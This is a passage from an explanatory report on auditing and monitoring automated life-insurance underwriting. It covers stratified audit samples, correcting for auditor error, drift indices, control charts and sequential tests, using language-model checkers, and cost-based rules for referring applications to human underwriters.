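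Insurers can enlarge a sample by combining several years, but this may hide a recent deterioration. Holt and Shubert split their 3,000 invented cases into four years and made the fourth much worse. The combined estimate rose only a little, because three steady years diluted the bad one. They recommend separating the results whenever the insurer changes its model, rules or sales partners, even though this makes each sample smaller. Many insurers change their programmes every year, so they may be unable to get a large sample of relevant cases.

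### Auditing some groups more heavily

An insurer that audits some groups more heavily draws a separate random sample from each group, or stratum. Munich Re recommends more holdouts at older ages and for larger policies, where errors cost the most, and fewer for young applicants with small policies.

Suppose the example insurer accepts 6,000 people over 50, with a severe-error rate of 5%, and 18,000 younger people, with a rate of 1%. A plain 5% sample would include about 300 of the older group. The insurer instead audits 600 people from each group and, with average luck, gets these results:

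| Age group | Accepted | Audited | Severe errors found | Customers each audit represents | Estimated severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 6,000 | 600 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 50 and under | 18,000 | 600 | 6 | 30 | 180 |

The auditors found 36 errors in 1,200 cases, but this 3% rate overstates the true rate because half of the sample comes from the riskier quarter of the business. The insurer therefore divides each error by the case's chance of selection. An error in the older group, where the chance was 1 in 10, counts as 10 errors, and one in the younger group counts as 30. The total is 480 errors, or 2% of the 24,000 cases.

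Statisticians call this inverse-probability or Horvitz–Thompson weighting. It works for any random design in which every case has a known chance of selection. That chance must be above zero, because no weight can make up for a group that the insurer never audits.

The heavier sampling narrows the margin for the over-50s from about 2.5 percentage points to 1.7. The margin for the whole business also narrows slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74 points. But if the insurer audited 1,000 older customers and only 200 younger ones, the overall margin would widen to about 1.1 points. Each younger customer in the sample would then represent 90, so one more error found among them would add 90 to the estimated total.

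*Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a statistics paper on audit samples, reduces the effect of such large weights by dividing by the sum of the weights actually drawn. This variant gives a steadier but slightly biased estimate. It makes no difference in the two-group example, where the insurer fixes the number of audits in each group in advance.

Choi and colleagues show how much a poor allocation can increase the error in an audit's estimate, although their evidence comes from AI models answering exam questions. They grouped one model's answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when they took equal numbers from every group, compared with 2.46 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. Equal numbers did badly because some groups were tiny, and auditing more answers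 from other groups would have been more informative. In the insurance example, equal numbers do well because the smaller group is still a quarter of the business and has a much higher error rate.

The models' stated confidence was often wrong, but this didn't bias the estimates, because Choi and colleagues used it only to form the groups. An insurer could likewise group applicants by its engine's risk score without trusting the score.

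### Correcting for auditors' mistakes

So far we have assumed that auditors recognise every severe error. Real auditors will miss some, because they overlook a diagnosis or because the file doesn't contain the evidence. If the example insurer's auditors recognise only 60% of severe errors, they will find about 14 of the 24 in their sample. The raw rate will then be 1.2%, and the insurer will estimate about 290 severe errors a year instead of the actual 480.

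Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe the standard correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. In terms of an audit, it is:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here s is the share of severe errors the auditors recognise, and f is the share of sound decisions they wrongly report as severe errors. If f is 0, the corrected rate is 1.2% ÷ 0.6 = 2%.

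The correction makes the estimate right on average but doesn't recover the lost precision. Even if the insurer knows the 60% exactly, the margin of error grows from 0.8 to about 1.0 percentage points. The insurer would need about 2,000 audits to match the precision that perfect auditors achieve with 1,200.

If the auditors also raise false findings in 1% of sound cases, they report about 14 real errors and 12 false ones, which gives an observed rate of 2.18%. This is close to the true rate of 2% only because the missed errors and false findings nearly cancel out. Almost half of the reported errors are false, so an insurer that rewrote its rules in response could end up refusing healthy people. The formula again recovers the true rate: (2.18% − 1%) ÷ (0.6 − 0.01) = 2%.

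When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the assumed false-finding rate, because almost all cases are sound and even a small percentage of them is a large number. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated disease surveys. In the insurance example, if the insurer wrongly believed that its auditors raised false findings in 0.5% of sound cases, it would estimate the true error rate at 2.8%. If it believed 1.5%, it would estimate 1.2%. A mistake about the share of severe errors that auditors recognise matters less. If the true share is 60%, assuming 50% would give an estimate of 2.4%, and assuming 70% would give 1.7%.

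An insurer therefore needs a good estimate of how often its auditors are wrong, for example from a second, more thorough review of some files. A small review may not be enough. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. After correction, the estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The formula can even produce a negative rate, which means the assumed error rates can't be right for the data.

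The same difficulty limits what an insurer can gain by having software read the audit files. A language model could check thousands of cases, but people would still have to check enough of its verdicts to estimate s and f. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings in which one AI model judged another's answers to written exam questions. Using the judge would have required fewer human checks than a direct audit in only six pairings, even with unlimited free verdicts, and in none on questions with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time but would have required four times as many human checks as a direct audit. Many judges approved too many wrong answers, a weakness that overall accuracy hides when most answers are right. Medical files differ from exam questions, but most underwriting decisions are also right, so an insurer that relies on overall accuracy could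 easily miss the same weakness in its software.

### Faults concentrated in one agency

A sample that measures the overall error rate well can still miss a serious problem in a small part of the business. Suppose one agency coaches its customers to hide illnesses. The example insurer accepts 240 of the agency's applications a year, and one in ten of those acceptances is a severe error. A 5% audit will include about 12 of the 240. The chance that none of the 12 is a severe error is 0.9^12, or about 28%.

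Even when the audit finds an error, the insurer may not recognise the pattern. Suppose all 24,000 accepted cases come from 100 agencies of this size, and the other 99 have a severe-error rate of 2%. Each of those ordinary agencies has about a 22% chance of at least one finding in its 12 audits, so about 21 of them will have at least one. If the insurer investigates only agencies with two or more findings, it will flag about two ordinary agencies by bad luck and have only a 34% chance of flagging the bad one.

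Auditing about 29 cases at the bad agency would give the insurer a 95% chance of finding at least one error there. But auditing 29 cases at every agency would raise the total from 1,200 to 2,900. The insurer could instead use other information, such as complaints or unusually low rates of disclosed illness, to decide where to add audits.

Software faults can be even more concentrated. If a dropped rule affects 20 accepted applicants a year, a 5% audit has a 36% chance of including none of them. The insurer would then have no evidence of the fault, however carefully its auditors reviewed the sampled cases.

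### What Munich Re and Fannie Mae recommend

In 2026, Munich Re advised Canadian life insurers to aim for several hundred to one thousand random holdouts a year, though it said no single percentage is correct. With a 2% severe-error rate, 300 holdouts would typically give an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%, and 1,000 would give 1.3% to 3.1%. A sample of 300 is enough to notice a very bad programme, but not to set a precise price. Munich Re acknowledges that smaller insurers may struggle to reach these numbers, especially for older applicants and large policies. An insurer that accepts 2,000 cases a year would have to hold out 15% of them to reach 300.

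American mortgage lenders have more formal rules. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, requires them to review a random sample of loans every month after closing. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026), a chapter of its Selling Guide, lets lenders either review 10% of each month's loans or calculate a statistical sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision over a period of up to six months. Under either method, reviewers must check the full file.

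If "2% precision" means a margin of two percentage points, the statistical method requires about 190 reviews every six months for a lender with defects in 2% of its loans, and about 460 for one with defects in 5%. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* (2023) says that the 10% method generally suits lenders with up to 3,500 loans a year, and that the statistical method suits larger lenders. At 3,500 loans a year, the 10% method requires 175 reviews every six months, which is close to the statistical method's 190 at a 2% defect rate. A lender ten times that size with the same defect rate would need 1,750 reviews under the 10% method and still about 190 under the statistical method.

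For the example insurer, the 10% method would require 2,400 audits a year and give an interval of about 1.5% to 2.6%. The statistical method would require about 380 audits a year, near the lower end of Munich Re's range. But a margin of two points is too wide for an insurer with a severe-error rate of about 2%, because the audits could hardly distinguish an excellent engine from one with twice the expected errors.

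A fixed 10% sample gives small lenders very little information. A lender with 500 loans a year reviews only 50, and if it finds no defects, its true defect rate could still be 6%. *Beyond the Guide* warns lenders with small statistical samples not to dismiss one or two defects, and recommends setting a minimum sample size.

Fannie Mae has recently loosened some of these rules. *Beyond the Guide* recommended calculating the statistical sample over three months, which requires more reviews than calculating it over six months. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026) removed that recommendation from the Selling Guide, along with a fixed 10% minimum for checks before a loan closes. The 10% option for checks after closing remains.

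Lenders must still draw separate samples from the loans they make and those they acquire, unless they acquire 100 or fewer a year. They must also add targeted reviews of risky loans, which can't replace the random sample. Fannie Mae used to require one review a year for every outside firm that originated loans for a lender. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Part D, Ensuring Quality Control* (2025) describes the replacement, which combines monthly random samples with targeted reviews of the risks they reveal. A single review had only a 10% chance of catching a firm with defects in one loan out of ten. The new approach lets lenders review many more loans from a firm, but only once they have some reason to suspect it.

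## What can continuous monitoring detect?

An audit of 5% of files has a 36% chance of missing a dropped rule that affects 20 customers a year, because the sample may include none of their files. Continuous monitoring avoids this problem by measuring every decision. But it can only use what the insurer's computers record at the time, such as the data received, the risk score and the risk class. If an applicant lies about smoking and no database record shows otherwise, the monitoring software counts him as a non-smoker.

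### What an insurer can measure

| Measure | Problem it may reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or changed inputs | A data feed has failed | A supplier has added more pharmacies |
| Distribution of risk scores | A faulty model update, or riskier applicants | An advertisement reached younger people |
| Acceptance and referral rates | An update dropped a rule | The insurer launched a new product |
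| Share of applicants who disclose an illness, by sales agent | An agent coaches customers to hide illnesses | The agent's customers are young |
| Overrides by underwriters | The engine misjudges certain cases | The underwriting guidelines changed |
| Differences in acceptance or price between groups | Unlawful discrimination | The groups differ in age |
| Complaints | Mismatched records or unfair refusals | News coverage prompted more people to complain |

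All these measures are available before anyone knows whether a decision was right. Insurers learn that from deaths, which take years to accumulate, and from audits, which produce findings sooner but cover only a sample. In a Munich Re survey presented at a Society of Actuaries (2019) seminar, 85% of insurers tracked deaths among accelerated customers separately from those among fully underwritten ones, but only 55% did the same for lapses (policies that end because customers stop paying premiums).

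Other industries have the same difficulty. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarised three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, the American government's standards institute. One barrier it identified was that the correct answers needed to judge a system often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Rao, Keller and colleagues focused on generative AI but considered their findings relevant to other machine learning too.

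Missing inputs are the easiest problem to detect. Suppose the example insurer receives 160 applications each working day, and its prescription supplier normally returns a history for 80% of them, or 128. That number typically varies by about five by chance. If a fault cut the rate to 65%, the insurer would receive 24 fewer histories than usual and could notice on the first day. An unnoticed fault could do a lot of damage, because an engine that treats an empty history as a sign of good health would accept more people.

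Monitoring can also reveal problems with sales agents. SCOR lists three warning signs: a jump in accelerated applications compared with earlier fully underwritten business, many withdrawals after selection for a holdout, and customers who report no medical history although a later prescription check shows one.

Continuous monitoring could detect the agency that coaches its customers to hide illnesses. The example insurer accepts 240 of the agency's applications a year, so at the usual acceptance rate the agency submits about 400, or 100 a quarter. If 30% of applicants elsewhere disclose an illness but only 15% of this agency's do, the insurer would see about 15 disclosures in a quarter instead of 30. That gap is more than three times the usual chance variation. The random audit had only a 34% chance of flagging this agency in a whole year.

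A low disclosure rate isn't proof of coaching, so the insurer should compare the agency with others whose customers are of similar ages, and then review some of its files. The measure may also become less useful once agents know about it, since they could tell customers to disclose hay fever but not heart disease. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable when people are judged by it.

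### Measuring drift

Lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current applicants still resemble the people whose data they used to build a model. They sort applicants into groups, such as ranges of the risk score, and compare each group's share now with its original share:

PSI = the sum, over all groups, of (share now − original share) × ln(share now ÷ original share)

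Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed. The table shows the calculation for an insurer whose best risk class has grown from 30% to 36% of customers.

| Risk class | Original share | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 30% | 36% | 0.0109 |
| Second | 30% | 29% | 0.0003 |
| Third | 25% | 22% | 0.0038 |
| Fourth | 15% | 13% | 0.0029 |

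The index is about 0.018. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. By this rule, the insurer would do nothing. But if it has 2,000 new customers a month, chance typically moves a 30% share by only about one percentage point, so the six-point rise is almost certainly real. It puts 120 extra people a month in the cheapest class. The index would reach 0.25 only if that class grew to about 52% of customers and the others shrank to 27%, 14% and 7%.

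The same rule is too sensitive for small groups. If an insurer sorts an agency's 100 customers into ten score ranges that originally held equal shares, the index will average about 0.09 even if nothing has changed, and it will exceed 0.1 roughly a third of the time.

In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain that statistical significance tests aren't an easy replacement for rules of thumb. Rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but significance tests can flag tiny changes in the large samples common in lending. One alternative they suggest is to measure how much the old and new distributions overlap. In the example, the overlap is 94%, so 6% of customers would have to change class to restore the original pattern. This is easier to interpret than 0.018, though somebody still has to decide whether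 6% is too much.

An insurer should check each input as well as the final score, because two changes can cancel out in the score if one makes applicants look safer and the other makes them look riskier. In the 2022 simulation, the index for one input averaged more than 0.25, but the index for the final risk groups averaged only 0.093. The input's index still fell below 0.25 in 27.5% of simulated samples, so a single check could have missed the change.

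A drift index also can't show whether the applicants changed or only the data about them. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that runs a credit search on everybody for marketing. A model that counts recent searches would then rate the whole population as riskier, although nobody's finances had changed. American life insurers that use credit data could have the same problem.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

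A control chart tracks one figure over time and triggers an alarm when it moves outside set limits. For a share p measured on n cases in each period, the usual limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The example insurer refers 40% of its roughly 770 applications a week, so its limits are 40% plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. If nothing changes, a weekly figure will fall outside them about once every seven years.

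Suppose a software update drops a rule that had referred 3% of applicants. The referral rate falls to 37%, which is well inside the limits. Chance variation would take about 11 weeks, on average, to push a weekly figure below the lower limit of 34.7%. By then, the system would have failed to refer about 250 applicants.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner because it adds up the weekly shortfalls. To detect a falling referral rate, the insurer calculates:

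new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 40% − this week's rate − k)

The allowance k, which keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total, is usually half the change the insurer wants to detect, or 1.5 points here. The insurer also chooses a limit for the total, say 5.3 points. If the referral rate is exactly 37% every week, the total rises to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and then 6 points, which triggers an alarm in the fourth week. With normal weekly variation, the average delay is also about four weeks, and fewer than 100 applicants escape referral. False alarms would occur about once in 15 years, roughly as often as with the control chart's lower limit. The insurer would need a second CUSUM to detect increases.

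Neither chart would help detect the dropped rule that affects 20 people a year, because losing that rule changes the overall referral rate by only 0.05 points. The insurer could instead count how often each rule applies. A rule that normally applies 20 times a year has only about a 5% chance of not applying in a given eight-week period. A faster method is to test the rule after every software update by submitting an invented application that should trigger it.

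### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when an insurer tracks many measures. If it tests 50 measures every day at a 1% false-alarm rate, it will get 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 false alarms a day on average, or about 180 a year. If each takes two hours to investigate, the insurer will spend about 360 hours a year on problems that don't exist, and its analysts may start to dismiss alarms without looking into them.

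Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce false alarms to one every 200 days. But a measure would then have to move about 3.9 standard errors from its normal value to trigger an alarm, instead of 2.6, so real faults would take longer to detect.

Repeatedly testing data as they accumulate also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst adds each month's audit results to the earlier ones and tests the total at the 5% level. Her chance of at least one false alarm is 5% if she tests once, but about 19% if she tests ten times, because each new total could be unusual by chance. If she continues indefinitely, she will eventually get a false alarm.

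Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated data to test a conventional statistical limit that should raise a false alarm 10% of the time. It met that target when they checked each sample once, but quickly exceeded it when they rechecked as data arrived. Dividing the 10% allowance among all the checks controlled false alarms but made the test much less able to detect real changes.

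### Tests that remain valid however often people look

A better solution is a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often anyone looks or when they stop. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed one that compares a model's current error rate with its original rate. Since neither rate is known exactly, the test uses a cautious estimate of each and raises an alarm when:

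lower limit on the current rate > upper limit on the original rate + tolerance

The tolerance is the increase in errors the user is willing to accept. The lower limit must stay valid at every check, and one way to calculate it is to treat the test as a series of bets.

In a simplified version, the example insurer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that its severe-error rate is above 2%. Each severe error auditors find doubles the money, and each sound case reduces it by about 2%. If the true rate is 2%, the gains and losses balance on average (0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.98 is approximately 1). A fair bet like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The insurer can therefore check the total after every audit, raise an alarm if it reaches $20, and keep its lifetime chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

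If the severe-error rate rises to 4% at the start of the test, reaching $20 takes about 420 audits on average, or a little over four months at 100 audits a month. If the rate rises to 8%, it takes about 90 audits. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same general pattern, that a test can detect larger increases in a model's errors sooner.

A long period of good results can delay detection. After a year at a 2% error rate, the imaginary $1 would typically have shrunk to less than a tenth of a cent. If the rate then doubled, the insurer would need more than another year of audits to reach $20. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting new tests regularly and raising an alarm when any of them crosses its limit. The lifetime guarantee then no longer holds, but if the insurer starts a 5% test every month, the average wait for a false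 alarm is at least 20 months.

These tests check whether errors have increased, whereas a drift index measures changes in the data, which can be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave an image-recognition model handwritten digits, some blurred, some overlaid with zigzags, and some shifted and distorted. Only the shifted and distorted digits consistently caused many more errors, though they arguably looked the least damaged to a person. An insurer likewise can't assume that the largest change in its data does the most harm.

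But testing error rates requires correct answers to compare decisions against, and in life insurance these come mainly from audits. The example insurer gets only 100 correct answers a month, however many applications its software measures.

### When every figure looks normal

Suppose the 38-year-old applicant smokes but says he doesn't. His prescription history is clean, his build is normal and his risk score is typical, so the engine puts him in the best non-smoker class. Nothing in the monitoring data could identify him, because his application looks just like those of thousands of honest people.

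Monitoring also can't detect applicants who lie if their share of all applicants stays the same. In Munich Re's audits, about 1.7% of the people checked had hidden their tobacco use. If that share has not changed since the programme started, none of the measures will change, because the original figures already include the effects of those lies. They also include the effects of any rule that was programmed incorrectly before launch.

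Monitoring may detect an increase in lying indirectly, through a fall in disclosure rates, but the insurer needs a suitable baseline. Rates from before the programme waived exams could be misleading, because the loss of the sentinel effect may lower disclosure even if the engine works as designed.

The insurer should also keep its original baseline. Suppose disclosure falls from 12% to 9% over three years, or by a quarter of a point each quarter. With 10,000 applications a quarter, chance typically moves the difference between consecutive quarters by a little under half a point, so an analyst who only compares each quarter with the previous one will probably see nothing unusual. If she compares the latest quarter with the first, she'll see a three-point fall, which is about seven times the typical chance variation. She'll still need blood tests or medical records to find out which applicants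 lied.

### Software that re-reads every file

A language model that re-reads every file could catch mistakes that don't show up in totals, such as the engine missing a diagnosis on page 80 of a medical record. But if 300 of the example insurer's 480 severe errors involve illnesses that aren't in any database the engine searched, even a perfect checker would miss all 300 unless the insurer gave it new evidence, such as health records that arrived after the sale.

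A checker that uses the same model as the underwriting system may repeat its mistakes. Suppose two models each misread 10% of difficult files. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread only about 1% of those files. But if the checker is the same model with different instructions, both could misread close to 10%. Frequent agreement between them would then be weak evidence that they were right. A model from another supplier may help, although it can still share some mistakes if both suppliers trained on similar data.

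Software verdicts can be useful even when they are often wrong, provided people check some of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small set of correct answers to remove the bias from a large set of automated ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

error rate = software's rate on unaudited files + (auditors' rate − software's rate on the audited files)

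Suppose software flags 5% of the 1,900 files that the example insurer doesn't audit in a month. On the 100 audited files, it flags 6%, while the auditors find severe errors in 3%. The software overstates the severe error rate by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5% + (3% − 6%) = 2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model answering exam questions, which they made harder partway through. At each step, they had one correct answer and 15 automated answers. The model's average error rate passed the acceptable level at step 280. A test using only the correct answers raised an alarm at about step 530, while the combined method raised one at about step 500, shortening the delay by about 12%. The alarm came earlier with stronger checking models, on average at step 461 with the strongest and step 528 with the weakest.

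The improvement is useful but modest. The main experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is probably too high for an insurer. The results also come from exam questions rather than insurance files. They fit Choi and colleagues' finding that AI judges rarely reduced the need for human checks.

Some monitoring methods don't use correct answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes one for detecting rising error rates. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes one that tracks how often models disagree, partly because the predicted events may lie far in the future, as in life insurance. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods like the first rely on assumptions about the monitored model that are hard to verify. In their image-recognition experiment, another method that used no correct answers never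 raised an alarm, although the model's errors had passed the limit.

### Too many flagged files

Re-reading every file can produce more flags than people can investigate. Suppose a checker catches 60% of the example insurer's severe errors and wrongly flags 5% of its sound decisions. It would flag 288 severe errors and 1,176 sound decisions a year, so only about one flag in five would be right. At half an hour per file, reviewing the flags would take about 730 hours.

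Accountants have struggled for decades with too many flags in continuous auditing, where software searches all of an organisation's transactions for possible errors. Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, describe how some organisations received so many flags that they switched the software off or returned to sampling. The researchers blame fixed rules in particular. If a rule flags every payment above $50,000, auditors can raise the limit to $75,000, but they won't know how many flags remain until they run the system again.

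Svanberg and colleagues instead trained a model to estimate the probability that each record was wrong, so auditors could review the most suspicious records first and stop when they ran out of time. The data came from a Swedish government pension agency and covered 131,039 people. About 5% of the records contained known errors in job end dates. A second technique identified the facts that contributed most to each estimate, so auditors would know where to look.

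Ranking flagged cases can save auditors a lot of work. In an earlier study of duplicate payments in an American county, which Svanberg and colleagues summarise, auditors found between about 57% and 75% of the errors by checking the highest-ranked 15% of flagged payments.

An insurer may not have enough examples to train such a model. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 known errors. The example insurer's random audit finds about 24 severe errors a year, so collecting 1,000 would take more than 40 years. The insurer could get there sooner by including smaller mistakes. If auditors disagreed with the engine's risk class in 19% of cases, as in Munich Re's data, it would take a little over four years. But most of these errors would be minor, and many would come from versions of the engine that the insurer no longer used.

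The examples can also be unrepresentative. The Swedish agency's included only errors that someone had already noticed and corrected, which the researchers thought were probably a fraction of the total. A model trained on such data may rank familiar errors highly and overlook others. An insurer that uses one should therefore continue its random audit, which can reveal errors the model misses.

### Responding to an alarm

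An insurer has to decide in advance how it will respond to each alarm. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners lacked agreed baselines and limits for AI systems, and that some didn't know what to do when they detected an anomaly. Workshop participants also asked who had the authority to act. At an insurer, someone should have the authority to stop automatic acceptances outside office hours, because customers can apply online at any time.

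The response should depend on how certain the fault is and how much harm it could do:

| Response | When the example insurer might use it | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The best risk class grows from 30% to 36% of customers | An analyst checks data feeds, software updates and recent sales |
| Widen the audit | Holdouts reveal more hidden smokers than usual | Auditors check 200 more cases a month in the affected groups |
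| Send more cases to people | Prescription histories are missing for one state | Underwriters decide all applications from that state |
| Suspend the engine | An update misreads applicants' ages | Underwriters decide about 2,000 extra cases a month |

The insurer doesn't have to try these responses in order. If the engine is misreading ages, the insurer has no reason to wait for audit results before suspending it. But a gradual change in risk scores may only mean that younger people are applying, and suspending the engine would delay thousands of sound applications.

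Full suspension is hard to sustain. The example insurer's underwriters normally handle about 1,330 referred applications a month. Without the engine's automatic acceptances, they would have to handle 3,330, two and a half times as many. Unless the insurer has spare staff, applicants will wait longer and underwriters may rush. Suspending only the product, state or data source with the fault is usually better, but the insurer can do this only if it records the data and software version behind each decision.

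The insurer also has to choose how often to check each measure, another question that the NIST workshops left open. A data feed can fail within minutes, so hourly checks make sense. A change in referral rates takes a few days or weeks of applications to become clear, and a change in audit results takes months.

Once the insurer has fixed a fault, it should run the affected applications through the corrected engine. Underwriters can then review the applications whose results change, starting with those from people who don't yet have a policy.

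## Which applications should go to a human underwriter?

Alarm limits apply to a whole programme, so an insurer also needs a way to decide which individual applications a person should see. The example insurer sends 16,000 of its 40,000 yearly applications to underwriters. It could select them with fixed triggers, such as a large policy, or estimate the risk in each case and compare that risk with the cost of a review.

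### Common triggers

Policy size and the applicant's age are the simplest triggers for human review. In Munich Re's 2024 survey, a third of American accelerated programmes offered their largest policies only to younger applicants, most often lowering the maximum policy size from age 50. Some programmes also set stricter conditions for large policies, such as requiring digital health data, and had underwriters review more of them.

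Age alone can be a misleading guide to which applications need a human underwriter. In *Accelerated Underwriting Analysis*, Pickett and Kachelmuss examined RGA's data on random holdouts from 2020 to early 2023. Slippage generally rises with age, but it was higher at ages 18 to 30 than at ages 31 to 40. Young people may see doctors less often, which would leave less about them in medical databases. An insurer could therefore refer an application to a human underwriter if the applicant's medical history is nearly empty, for that reason alone.

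Medical triggers for referral are often crude. An engine might refer anyone who has had two asthma attacks, but Osman, van Zyl and Mohammed (2026) report in *New RGA Study* that 95% of people with well-controlled asthma qualify for standard or near-standard prices. They recommend follow-up questions about hospital stays, steroid treatment and smoking, so that the engine refers only severe or unstable cases. For sleep apnoea, a follow-up question could cover how regularly the applicant uses a breathing machine. For diabetes, the engine could apply blood-sugar limits that depend on age and treatment.

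Osman and colleagues estimate that such changes could safely remove 15–40% of referrals to medical directors, the doctors who advise on difficult cases. The estimate doesn't cover ordinary referrals to underwriters. RGA sells an underwriting engine.

Conflicting data are another reason to involve a person. If an applicant reports no medication but his prescription history shows insulin, somebody has to find out whether he lied or the engine matched him to another person's record.

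An insurer with a predictive model can also refer everyone whose score is worse than a set cutoff. But a model may give a confident score to someone unlike anybody in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses "novelty rejection" for refusing to decide such cases, and "ambiguity rejection" for refusing when the training data includes similar cases but the model can't separate the good ones from the bad. A score cutoff deals mainly with ambiguity, so the insurer needs a separate check for unusual applicants.

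Finally, the insurer can refer every application that its engine would decline or price above the standard rate. This trigger mainly protects applicants, whereas most of the others protect the insurer.

### How a cutoff changes who gets accepted

Janz and Morant (2019), in *The Impact on Relative Mortality and Prevalence from Triage*, divided about 500,000 fully underwritten people into two groups by whether they scored at least 600 on a credit-based risk score. The mix of risk classes was nearly the same in both groups, but within every class, the higher-scoring group had lower mortality. An insurer that used this cutoff would accept people with lower-than-average mortality without tests and send people with higher-than-average mortality to its underwriters. The risk classes the underwriters assigned wouldn't show the difference.

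A score that imitates traditional underwriting has nearly the opposite effect. It sends most of the people who deserve the best prices down the fast route and leaves underwriters with more standard risks, while mortality within each class changes little. Janz and Morant say most real programmes fall between these extremes, so insurers should expect both the class mix and mortality within classes to change.

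A change in the class mix can eliminate a profit even if average mortality stays the same. The table shows an example, with mortality and premiums scaled so that average mortality is 100.

| Risk class | Premium | Group A: share | Group A: mortality | Group B: share | Group B: mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90 | 40% | 85 | 50% | 90 |
| Preferred | 101 | 30% | 95 | 40% | 105 |
| Standard | 133 | 30% | 125 | 10% | 130 |

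Average mortality is 100 in both groups. But more people in Group B pay the cheaper rates, so its average premium is 99, compared with 106 in Group A. Claims equal 94% of premiums in Group A and 101% in Group B. An insurer that compared only the mortality of its fast and traditional routes would miss this loss.

An insurer that looks only at its average error rate can also miss the effect of loosening a cutoff. Suppose the example insurer accepts another 2,000 applicants straight through, and 4% of these acceptances are severe errors. Its overall severe-error rate rises only from 2% to about 2.2%, although the new acceptances are twice as likely to be severe errors as the old ones. To judge the cutoff, the insurer should look at audit results for applicants who barely passed it.

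Applications placed in the best risk class deserve particular attention. Pickett and Kachelmuss found that this class had the highest acceleration rate and more than 1.5 times the average slippage. One reason is that nobody in the best class can belong in a better one, so no favourable errors offset the unfavourable ones.

### When a review is worth its cost

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives Chow's rule, the classic answer to when a machine should refuse to decide. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a refusal, the machine should refuse when its chance of being wrong exceeds c. With c = 0.2, it should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for refusing varies from case to case.

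An insurer needs a few more terms, because reviewers make mistakes and delays can drive customers away:

- p is the chance that accepting the application would be a severe error.
- d is the chance that a reviewer finds the error.
- L is the loss the insurer avoids by finding it.
- c is the cost of the review.
- f is the expected cost of delaying or losing a sound applicant.

If the insurer accepts the application without a review, its expected loss is p × L. If it refers the application, it pays c for the review and loses f if the applicant is sound. It also still loses L if the reviewer misses an error, which happens with probability p × (1 − d). Referral is cheaper when:

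c + (1 − p) × f + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

This simplifies to:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f

The left side is the review's expected benefit, and the right side is its expected cost. Solving for p gives the referral threshold, (c + f) ÷ (d × L + f). The table uses invented figures, with L = $8,000 and c = $150.

| Chance that the reviewer finds a severe error (d) | Cost of delaying or losing a sound applicant (f) | Refer if the risk is above |
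|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | 1.9% |
| 60% | $0 | 3.1% |
| 30% | $0 | 6.3% |
| 60% | $50 | 4.1% |

On cost alone, an insurer with weaker reviewers should refer fewer applications, because each review costs the same but is less likely to find a severe error. In the example insurer's accepted cases, where the average risk is 2%, a perfect reviewer would save an average of $160 a file, slightly more than the review costs. A reviewer who finds 60% of severe errors would save only $96. The insurer could refer fewer cases or give its underwriters better evidence.

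Underwriters often get no new evidence when software refers an application to them. Software decides 70–80% of British applications without an underwriter, according to conference slides by Apte. Only about 10% of the rest get extra data such as health records, and underwriters assess the others manually. Without extra data, an underwriter may spot a misread diagnosis but will rarely find a hidden illness.

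### Putting realistic numbers into the rule

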